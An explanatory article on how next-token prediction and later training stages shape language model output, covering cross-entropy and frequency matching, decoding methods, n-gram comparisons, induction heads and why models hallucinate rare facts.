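# Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning: how pattern frequency in training shapes what language models write

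## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is, given the text so far. It can write essays or computer code by picking one piece, adding it to the text and computing again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers first train a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) to predict the next piece of existing text, using a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Then they adjust the network with further training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

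Because a model first learns by predicting text, it might only repeat what was common in that text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that understanding language models requires looking at the problem they were trained to solve, next-word prediction on internet text, and expecting it to affect how they handle even tasks that look nothing like it, such as arithmetic. Its analysis leaves out the later training, on the grounds that the prediction step lasts much longer. An answer for today's models has to cover both steps. It also requires some mathematics to define "common" exactly and to show exactly how training pulls a model towards what is common.

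### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A common word like "cat" is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

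The text so far is called the context. For any context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Together they form the conditional distribution over the next token. Aboulalaâ warns against the common description of a model as predicting the next best word, because the model outputs only this distribution. A separate step, with its own rules, chooses a token from it.

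The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 after "the cat sat on the", and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "mat". The two-token ending has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each further token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so any particular long text has a tiny probability, even a good one.

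These probabilities measure how typical a text is, not whether it is correct. Aboulalaâ points out that an ungrammatical sentence gets a small probability rather than zero, and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A false sentence that many people write can easily get a higher probability than a true one that few write.

### What training minimises

The loss measures how bad a prediction was. At a single position in a text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, and its unit is the nat. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. Each training step computes this loss on a small random batch of text, works out which way to shift each parameter to lower it, and shifts them all slightly. Training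 then repeats this with another batch.

Now suppose the context "the cat sat on the" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "mat" 60 times, "floor" 30 times and "roof" 10 times. The model sees the same context each time, so it has to give the same probabilities each time. Write $p$ for the observed frequencies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss over the 100 occurrences is

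$$L(q)=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

A model that gives each of the three continuations a probability of one third has a loss of log 3 = 1.099 nats. A model that gives the most common continuation 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each does worse, with a loss of 1.262 nats, because on 40 of the 100 occasions it gave only 0.05 to what came next. A model that gave "roof" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss. Copying the observed frequencies gives a loss of 0.898 nats, the lowest possible for any choice of $q$.

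To see why, split the loss into two parts:

$$L(q)=\underbrace{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}_{\text{entropy of } p}+\underbrace{\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

The entropy is the 0.898 nats. It depends only on the text, so training cannot reduce it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the uniform guess it is 1.099 − 0.898 = 0.201 nats, which is the price of guessing uniformly when the truth is 60/30/10. (KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value.)

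*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reaches the same result using calculus. At the minimum of the loss, the ratio $p_k/q_k$ must be equal for every token, and since the $p_k$ and the $q_k$ each add up to 1, that ratio must be 1. The paper is about recommender systems, which predict the next item a shopper or viewer will pick, but the loss is the same.

This frequency matching results from the small shifts made during training, without anyone having to program it in. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), which analyzes the last layer of language models, gives the error signal for each token's score as the model's probability minus the observed frequency, with the difference multiplied by how often the context occurs. Under the uniform guess, "mat" and "roof" both have a probability of 0.33. Training raises the score of "mat" because its observed frequency is 0.6, and lowers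 the score of "roof" because its observed frequency is 0.1. These adjustments cancel out only when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

Frequency also determines how much each context counts toward the loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, rewrite the loss as a sum over distinct contexts, each weighted by its share of the training data. A context that makes up a millionth of the data therefore barely affects the average loss, even if the model predicts it badly. Han and colleagues note that developers usually stop training once the average loss stops improving much, when the model may still fit rare tokens poorly.

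Real networks do not reach the best case described above. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, a 2020 paper on the theory of next-word prediction, attributes this to imperfect optimisation, limited data and limits on what a network can express. Godey and Artzi describe one limit on what a network can express. A model compresses each context into a vector (a list of numbers) much shorter than the vocabulary, so it cannot produce all possible sets of distributions, however long it is trained.

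How far a model's probabilities end up from the true ones depends on the context. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) tested this in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* with a small model of four million parameters. They generated its training text from the word-triple frequencies of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, so they knew the true distribution after every pair of words. Among pairs that occurred equally often, the model's probabilities were further from the truth when more continuations were plausible. The model consistently erred by giving some probability to words that never follow the pair. The paper measures ambiguity as the exponential of the entropy, which gives about 2.5 effective continuations for the cat example. A context like that is easy to learn, but one that hundreds of words could follow is much harder, so frequency matching describes a model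 better when there are few options.

### From probabilities to text

Decoding turns the list of probabilities into a token. The simplest method is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable, where the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. A model that had learned 60/30/10 would write "mat" in about 60 of 100 attempts. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, drawing one token at a time also produces each whole text with the probability the model gives it.

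The trouble is the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, then a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model goes on to build on it. So most systems reshape the list before drawing. Temperature, written $T$, is the standard way of doing it:

$$q_k^{(T)}=\frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. Greedy decoding, the limit as $T$ goes to zero, always takes the most probable token. Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95, and discards the rest.

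| Decoding | "mat" | "floor" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The same model can thus write the majority continuation 60% of the time or every time, depending on the decoding method. If a continuation is right in 45% of such contexts, always writing it "over-represents it", as Aboulalaâ puts it. Monotonous output is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has learned only the common continuations. The model may have learned the less common ones too, and the decoding may have removed them.

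Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose "mat" has probability 0.6 and "floor" has 0.3. After "mat", the most likely next token has probability 0.4, while after "floor", a full stop has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "mat" and produces a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although "floor" followed by a full stop has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

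How much decoding matters in practice varies. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of a model's possible answers more equal, but one answer can still dominate if it was much more likely to begin with. In an experiment in *B-score* (2025), OpenAI's model GPT-4o had to pick a digit in 1,000 separate conversations. At temperature 0, it gave its most likely answer every time. At temperature 1.5, it still picked 7 about 40% of the time.

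The effect can also be small. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote stories with a female protagonist 78.6% of the time at temperature 1, 80.5% at temperature 0.5 with top-p 0.9, and 81.7% with greedy decoding. For a single 78.6/21.4 choice, the temperature formula would have given about 93% at temperature 0.5. A likely explanation is that the split differs between prompts. If some story prompts nearly always lead to a woman and others nearly always to a man, changing the decoding settings can shift the share for each prompt only slightly.

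Decoding settings can also make a model reuse more wording from its training text. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the whole training text of Pythia-12B, an open research model, for the token runs that the model wrote. At temperature 1, 93% of its ten-token runs did not occur in the training text, compared with 71% at temperature 0.5. At the lower temperature, 98% of its hundred-token runs were still new, so the additional reuse was mostly of stock phrases, and copying of long passages remained uncommon.

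Users of some current models cannot change the decoding settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature or top-p setting a user sends. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for calling models. An outside observer of these models therefore sees the combined effect of the learned probabilities and the company's decoding.

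### Contexts that never occurred before

The cat example used a context that occurred 100 times in the training text, but most contexts occur far less often, if at all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, while the training text contains only trillions of tokens. Real language uses a tiny fraction of those sequences, but even that fraction is far too large for the training text to cover.

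Merrill and colleagues measured how the share of token runs found in training text falls as the runs get longer. They compared the Pile, a public training collection of 334 billion tokens, with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after it was compiled. Only 5% of the two-token runs in the newer text were missing from the Pile, compared with 98% of ten-token runs and all hundred-token runs. The longest run ending at a given position that also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found a similar range with other prompts and models: nearly all runs shorter than four tokens had occurred in the training text, and almost none longer than six had.

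An n-gram model's table of counts is of little help with contexts longer than a few words. A question typed into a chatbot is often dozens of tokens long, and the count for that exact context is almost always zero. Aboulalaâ similarly notes that any new text has probability zero under the raw frequencies of the training text as a whole.

When a context occurs only once in the training text, the observed frequency of whatever followed it is 100%. Taken literally, the frequency-matching result therefore implies that a model would reach the lowest possible loss by memorising the entire training text and giving each recorded continuation a probability of 1. Godey and Artzi found that nearly all contexts in batches of ordinary web text were unique, so this case is much more common than the cat example.

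A language model differs from a giant table because its contexts share parameters. The network turns each context into a vector of a few thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of the same length, and a token's score is the inner product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Contexts with similar continuations end up with similar vectors. If "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" in the training text, the training step that raises its score there also raises its score after "the kitten lay down on the", even if the second phrase never occurred. Shared parameters make it hard for the model to treat the two contexts separately, and because the parameters are limited, treating them alike mostly improves its predictions.

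For a long context, the relevant frequency is something like the number of similar contexts in the training text, with similarity determined by the network itself. Zucchet and colleagues tried to measure this by taking 100,000 stretches of training-type text, recording the vector that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model computed at each position, and counting how many other vectors lay close by. Then they checked how well the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's predictions agreed with the larger model's. The larger model's predictions are only a stand-in for the truth, since that model is itself imperfect. At equal frequency, the two models again disagreed more where more continuations were plausible. But they agreed closely on some contexts that were rare by this measure, and these turned out to rely on copying from earlier in the same text. For example, a name that never appeared in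 the training text is easy to predict once it has appeared two sentences back, so its frequency in training can't explain the prediction.

### The stages of training

Training a finished language model involves more than next-token prediction. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual sequence of training stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes the longest. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

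All training after this point is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on chosen example answers. At this stage, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT was trained on about ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million.

The next stage is preference training. People, or increasingly other models, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable.

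The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in fields like mathematics or programming, and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code.

In practice, developers repeat, merge or skip stages. Lambert sees a trend towards using more computing power at every stage, with a growing share going to RLVR, and in 2026 towards training models on tasks that take many steps. Only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the cross-entropy loss, so the frequency-matching result applies only to those two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers replace web text as the source of the frequencies. Preference training and RLVR use judgements of whole answers, and an answer can score well no matter how rarely anyone has written anything like it.

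## How closely predictions follow counts in the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can count what it contains and compare a model's probabilities with the counts. The usual yardstick is an n-gram model, which predicts from counts alone. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model uses only the n − 1 words before the gap:

$$p(w\mid \text{last } n-1 \text{ words})=\frac{\text{count of those words followed by } w}{\text{count of those words}}$$

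A unigram model (n = 1) uses no context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit at four or five, because longer runs of words are too rare to count. In its example, a trigram model continuing "London is the biggest city in" uses only "city in", so it can't favour England over Japan.

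Even short contexts are sometimes missing from the training text. The standard remedy is backing off, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines as dropping the oldest word of the context, and then the next oldest, until the remaining words do occur. Suppose a 5-gram model has to continue "the hamster sat on the", and a training text of 10 million words has these (invented) counts:

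| Context | Occurrences | then "floor" | then "mat" | then "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hamster sat on the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat on the | 400 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| on the | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| the | 500,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 350 |
| no context | 10,000,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 900 |

The four-word context never occurred, so the model drops "hamster" and uses the second row. "Floor" gets 20%, "mat" gets 5%, and "piano" gets zero, although a hamster could sit on a piano. A variant called Stupid Backoff avoids the zero by backing off separately for each candidate word, and multiplies by 0.4 for every context word it drops. "Floor" then scores 0.4 × 80/400 = 0.08, and "piano" scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 60/20,000 = 0.00048. These scores don't add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities, but they are good enough for comparing words.

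### Frequency, n-grams and similarity

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made a broad comparison of this kind using 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the design behind most current language models. The rest were Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token.

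The test material was a set of ordinary web sentences, none of which occurred in the models' training text. From each sentence the researchers picked one word at random, the fifth or later, and recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave it. They then calculated three simpler numbers for the same word: its overall frequency, its 5-gram score with Stupid Backoff, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. For similarity they used fastText, an older program that assigns each word a fixed vector, and measured the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of its context. Finally they fitted a weighted sum:

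$$\log p_{\text{model}}\approx a+b_1\log p_{\text{1-gram}}+b_2\log p_{\text{5-gram}}+b_3\,\text{similarity}$$

At best, the weighted sum reproduced between 86% and 98% of the word-to-word variation in a model's log-probability, depending on the model.

That headline figure is the best fit, which comes very early in training, when a model's predictions reflect little more than how common each word is. The fit then drops sharply. In models with fewer than about half a billion parameters it levels off, and even in the largest it stays above 50%. So for a fully trained model, three simple numbers account for somewhat more than half of the variation. The largest model in the study trained on 300 billion tokens, far fewer than developers use now, so the share may well be lower for current models.

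The fit is also weaker evidence that the model stores counts than it might seem. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the analysis with counts from a different collection of text than the one the model had trained on, and the results hardly changed. Much of the agreement must therefore come from regularities of English that any large collection contains. Two good predictors of English will tend to agree on which words are likely, even if they work differently.

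### Short patterns first, longer ones later

The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ changed during training in much the same way in every model. At first the weight on word frequency rose steeply, along with the weight on similarity, while the 5-gram weight stayed near zero or slightly below it. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose, after which the changes slowed. Simple correlations showed the shift in more detail, with the models' predictions coming closest to unigram probabilities first, then to bigrams, then to trigrams and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the researchers tried.

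Changing the random starting point or the network design made almost no difference to this order. Small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same text in the same sequence gave test words very similar probabilities at every checkpoint from step 80 on (correlation of at least 0.93). This suggests that the order comes from the task of next-token prediction and not from the details of the network. But the evidence is weaker for Mamba and RWKV, because those models had only 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens.

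Michaelov and Levy (2026) report in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that the Pythia models, a family of open research transformers, match bigram and trigram statistics most closely around step 1,000 of 143,000. So these models spent more than 99% of their training moving away from two- and three-word statistics.

The loss partly explains the order. A common word gives an error signal every time it occurs, in any context, while a particular five-word run may occur only a handful of times. But this doesn't explain why training sometimes stalls between stages. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, propose that it stalls because errors cancel out. Suppose a model uses only the last two words, and its training text contains "London is the biggest city in England" as often as "Tokyo is the biggest city in Japan".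 After "city in", it gives England and Japan equal probability, which is too low for England in the first sentence and too high in the second. As long as the model treats the two contexts alike, these errors average to zero, so the gradient is almost zero until the model's predictions begin to depend on the first word.

In their experiment, the loss of a small transformer fell in steps, pausing at the levels that unigram, bigram and trigram predictions would give before reaching the 4-gram level. The sequences were artificial and each followed its own random rules, so the model had to infer the statistics from the sequence itself. Their proof also assumes a simplified network and holds only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large parameters. It shows how loss can fall in steps, but whether the same cancellation controls the pace of learning on real text is still open.

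### Word frequency matters less in larger models

Models come to rely less on word frequency and more on longer contexts, and this shift goes further in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues found that small models kept giving more weight to frequency and less to 5-grams than larger models did, right to the end of training. The models never stopped giving common words extra probability, even after allowing for 5-gram scores. Some of this is sensible, since five-word counts are often tiny or zero and a word's overall frequency is then useful evidence.

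Two studies from 2026 measured the trend more directly, one using surprisal (the loss at a single word) and the other using probabilities. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) compared the surprisal of 15,155 words with how rare those words were in the training text. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings were identical, was 0.61 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.51 at 410 million and 0.44 at 12 billion.

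They also followed the 70-million-parameter model through training. The correlation reached 0.95 at step 128, when the model predicted words almost entirely by how common they were. By step 4,000, about 3% of the way through training, it had dropped to about 0.6, and it stayed there for the remaining 139,000 steps. They did not track the larger models this way. Their test words were all metaphors, such as "prying" in "prying eyes", so the exact numbers may not hold for other words.

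Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar decline for longer patterns. They compared models' rankings of possible next words in 3,085 unfinished sentences with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia. The correlation fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. It was also lower in models trained on text with duplicate documents removed, which suggests that repeated passages make a model more likely to produce fixed runs of words.

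One of their sentences shows a larger model relying less on counts and more on the rest of the sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the five most likely continuations for a 160-million-parameter model included "new", which is common after "a" but unrelated to bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five had "colony" instead, along with "swarm" and what was probably the first piece of "wasp". People who completed the sentence most often wrote "hive".

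A correlation of 0.44 with frequency is still substantial, but it does not mean the models have a bias of that size. Rare words are harder to predict on average, so even a perfect predictor's surprisal would correlate with rarity. The trend does show that larger models use context better. Michaelov and Levy point to earlier findings that more powerful models give rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, lower surprisal than weaker models do.

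### Matching one prediction at a time

A weighted sum over thousands of words describes a model on average. A year earlier, in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) had asked the more demanding question of whether, for each individual prediction, some count in the training text gives the same answer.

His rules extend ordinary n-grams. For each of the last seven tokens or fewer, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. Take the context "the tired dog". Keeping everything means counting what follows "the tired dog" in the training text. Dropping "tired" means counting what follows "the dog". Putting a wildcard in its place means counting what follows "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase of that shape, all added together. If $\alpha$ is the resulting pattern, the rule gives token $t$ the probability

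$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\text{count of } \alpha \text{ followed by } t}{\text{count of } \alpha \text{ followed by anything}}$$

Seven tokens of context allow 378 rules. For every position in a set of new texts, Nguyen calculated each rule's prediction and picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. He then checked whether that rule and the model ranked the same token as most likely. He did this for a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

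| Rules to choose from | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent context that occurs in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Best recent context of up to seven tokens | 65% | 53% |
| The same, with dropped tokens allowed | 71% | 59% |
| The same, with wildcards allowed too | 79% | 68% |

In one story, the model had to continue a sentence that began "Roxy loved to". Its top prediction was "play", though the story continued with "climb". The best rule also predicted "play". This rule kept the full stop before the name and the words "loved to", but replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard, so its counts came from stories about other characters. The model's prediction matched a frequent pattern even though the exact context may have been new.

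Nguyen also looked at which predictions the rules fit best. He trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same text in different random orders, then compared their predictions after about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the five copies agreed, some ordinary n-gram rule usually came close to their shared prediction, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. The frequency of the full context was a weaker guide, since the rules fit some contexts that occurred only once well and others not at all. A plausible explanation is that all the copies learn a usable regularity if the training text contains one, and otherwise their predictions depend on the order of the training data.

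### What the fits leave open

Nguyen calls his rules descriptive rather than explanatory. The procedure needs the model's prediction before it can pick a rule, so it cannot forecast what the model will do. With up to 378 candidates, some will match by luck. Only the fixed rule in the first row of the table can be applied without knowing the model's prediction, and it matches the model's top token about half the time. Much of the gap between 44% and 68% on Wikipedia therefore depends on selecting the relevant part of the context, which the rules don't explain.

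Matching the top token is also a looser standard than matching the whole distribution. Even with the best rule for each position, turning the rule's distribution into the model's would require moving 27% of the probability on average for TinyStories and 39% for Wikipedia.

A good fit to counts doesn't show that a network stores counts. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, trained transformers on strings from artificial n-gram models. Plain counting beat the transformers on models with arbitrary tables, where similar contexts had unrelated continuations. In the hardest case, counting had a KL divergence of 50 from the true distribution, and the best transformer had 86. In the other models, similar contexts had similar continuations, and the transformers beat counting on all but the smallest. With seven symbols of context and an alphabet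 of 256, their divergence was 17, compared with 68 for counting. So transformers are rather poor at storing arbitrary counts, and their advantage comes from sharing parameters between similar contexts.

Average agreement also depends on which tokens are tested. Michaelov and colleagues took one word from each sentence of everyday prose, where most words are fairly predictable from their neighbours. They excluded sentences with any capital letter after the first word, so their test has almost no names. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, perhaps 10 tokens out of 200 carry the results of calculations, and the other 190 belong to phrases like "so we get". A rule that got only those 190 right would agree with the solution 95% of the time and be useless for solving the problem. Average agreement therefore can't settle how well models do on rare tasks, or whether they contain circuits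 that calculate.

All of these models are also small by current standards, and the studies measured them after next-token prediction alone, with no reinforcement learning. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest Pythia models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the same late phase when the three simple measures fit them worst. Nguyen thinks the best models of his day clearly went well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

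### Counts inside the prompt

Word patterns in the prompt can override those in the training text. Suppose a prompt reads "Harry Plotkin phoned. Then Harry". On the web, "Potter" very often follows "Harry", and "Harry Plotkin" may never occur. A good model will still give "Plotkin" a high probability here.

In a transformer, this depends on attention heads. A head is a component that moves information between positions in the text: at each position it assigns weights to earlier positions, and adds a mix of their contents to the vector there. Two kinds of head, in different layers of the network, work together to continue the prompt (treating each word as one token):

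1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Plotkin" now also records that the token before it was "Harry".
2. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, compares the current token, the final "Harry", with these records. The match is at "Plotkin", so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the score of "Plotkin" as the next token.
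4. Other parts of the network may raise the score of "Potter" because of the training text. If the copied signal is stronger, "Plotkin" comes out ahead.

The first three steps don't depend on how many times "Harry Plotkin" occurred in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the same circuit for the sequence ABCAB, which the circuit continues with C. These two kinds of head are enough in small models without other components, but larger models use more complicated versions.

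Researchers find induction heads with a test in which training frequencies can't help the model. They feed it a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the first half, but it can predict the second half perfectly by copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which proposes a separate copying component for language models, found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

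In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off induction heads in models that had to pick up the pattern in artificial token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

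The same machinery can do more than copy the last match. Suppose a longer prompt mentions Harry Plotkin twice and Uncle Harry Dunn once, then ends with "Uncle Harry". Matching on "Harry" alone favours "Plotkin" over "Dunn" by two to one, while matching on "Uncle Harry" finds only "Dunn". These are bigram and trigram predictions, with counts taken from the prompt instead of the training text. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports heads that match on the longer context. Two previous-token heads in successive layers record the last two tokens, and a later head gives weight to whatever followed the same pair earlier in the prompt. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds that partial matches can also count, which lets the circuit blend shorter and longer contexts much as backing off does.

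Models learn this ability in pretraining, through next-token prediction. Most documents repeat names and phrases, so copying them lowers the loss. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as the model's use of the prompt improves sharply. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that these heads form only after a model has learned n-grams from its training text. Training rewards a general copying procedure, which also works on names and symbols that the training text never contained.

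It is less clear how far learning from examples in the prompt frees a model from frequency. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on strings from many small artificial languages, each with its own rules for which symbol could follow which, and tested them on new languages. Counts from training could not identify a new language, so the transformers had to work from the examples in the prompt. A large transformer's predictions were still closer to trigram counts over the prompt than to the true rules of the language, with average differences of 0.21 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

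## Rare facts, repeated passages and invented answers

An induction head can copy a name only if the prompt already contains it. When someone asks for a stranger's birthday, the date has to come from the model's parameters, and the model can learn it only if some training document mentions it. Spelling and grammar don't depend on single documents. A model can form the plural of a noun that was rare in training because thousands of other nouns follow the same rule and similar contexts share parameters. Birthdays follow no such rule, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from those of ten thousand others.

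In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call facts that follow no pattern "arbitrary facts". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday in day-month form, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it wrote 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The true date is in autumn. All three answers are wrong, but they have the form of a date, which the training text repeats constantly. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

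### Accuracy and the number of mentions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as each quiz question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers concluded that the relationship was causal. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

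Newer measurements include much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked the roughly 8,900 results against publication databases. Since outsiders can't count the training text of most of these models, the researchers used the number of published works on a topic, $S$, as a stand-in. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted the curve

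$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a model with 70 billion parameters. On climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, the curve gives a quality of 0.58. On preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives 0.15.

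Model size and topic together account for 60% of the variation, and size accounts for most of that. According to the fitted curve, ten times as many parameters help about as much as 1,600 times as much literature. This comparison probably understates the effect of repetition, because a bigger literature mostly contains more papers, not more mentions of each paper. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model also recalled less famous work.

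Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A network has to represent more facts than it has dimensions, so the vectors for different facts overlap, and retrieving one fact picks up traces of others. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others, and the researchers didn't vary the training text.

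When a model has learned a fact too weakly to retrieve it, it often writes a frequent pattern instead. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Even the best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

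### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it either complete the passage or answer a question about it. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. A model passed a test if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

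GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. Popularity mattered much more for recall than for storage. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
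| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Letting the model write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and by 11 for popular ones. These were single facts that need no calculation, so the extra text probably helps the model retrieve what it has stored. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the training text, and everything on Wikipedia is fairly prominent. The results may be worse for facts from obituaries or town meeting minutes.

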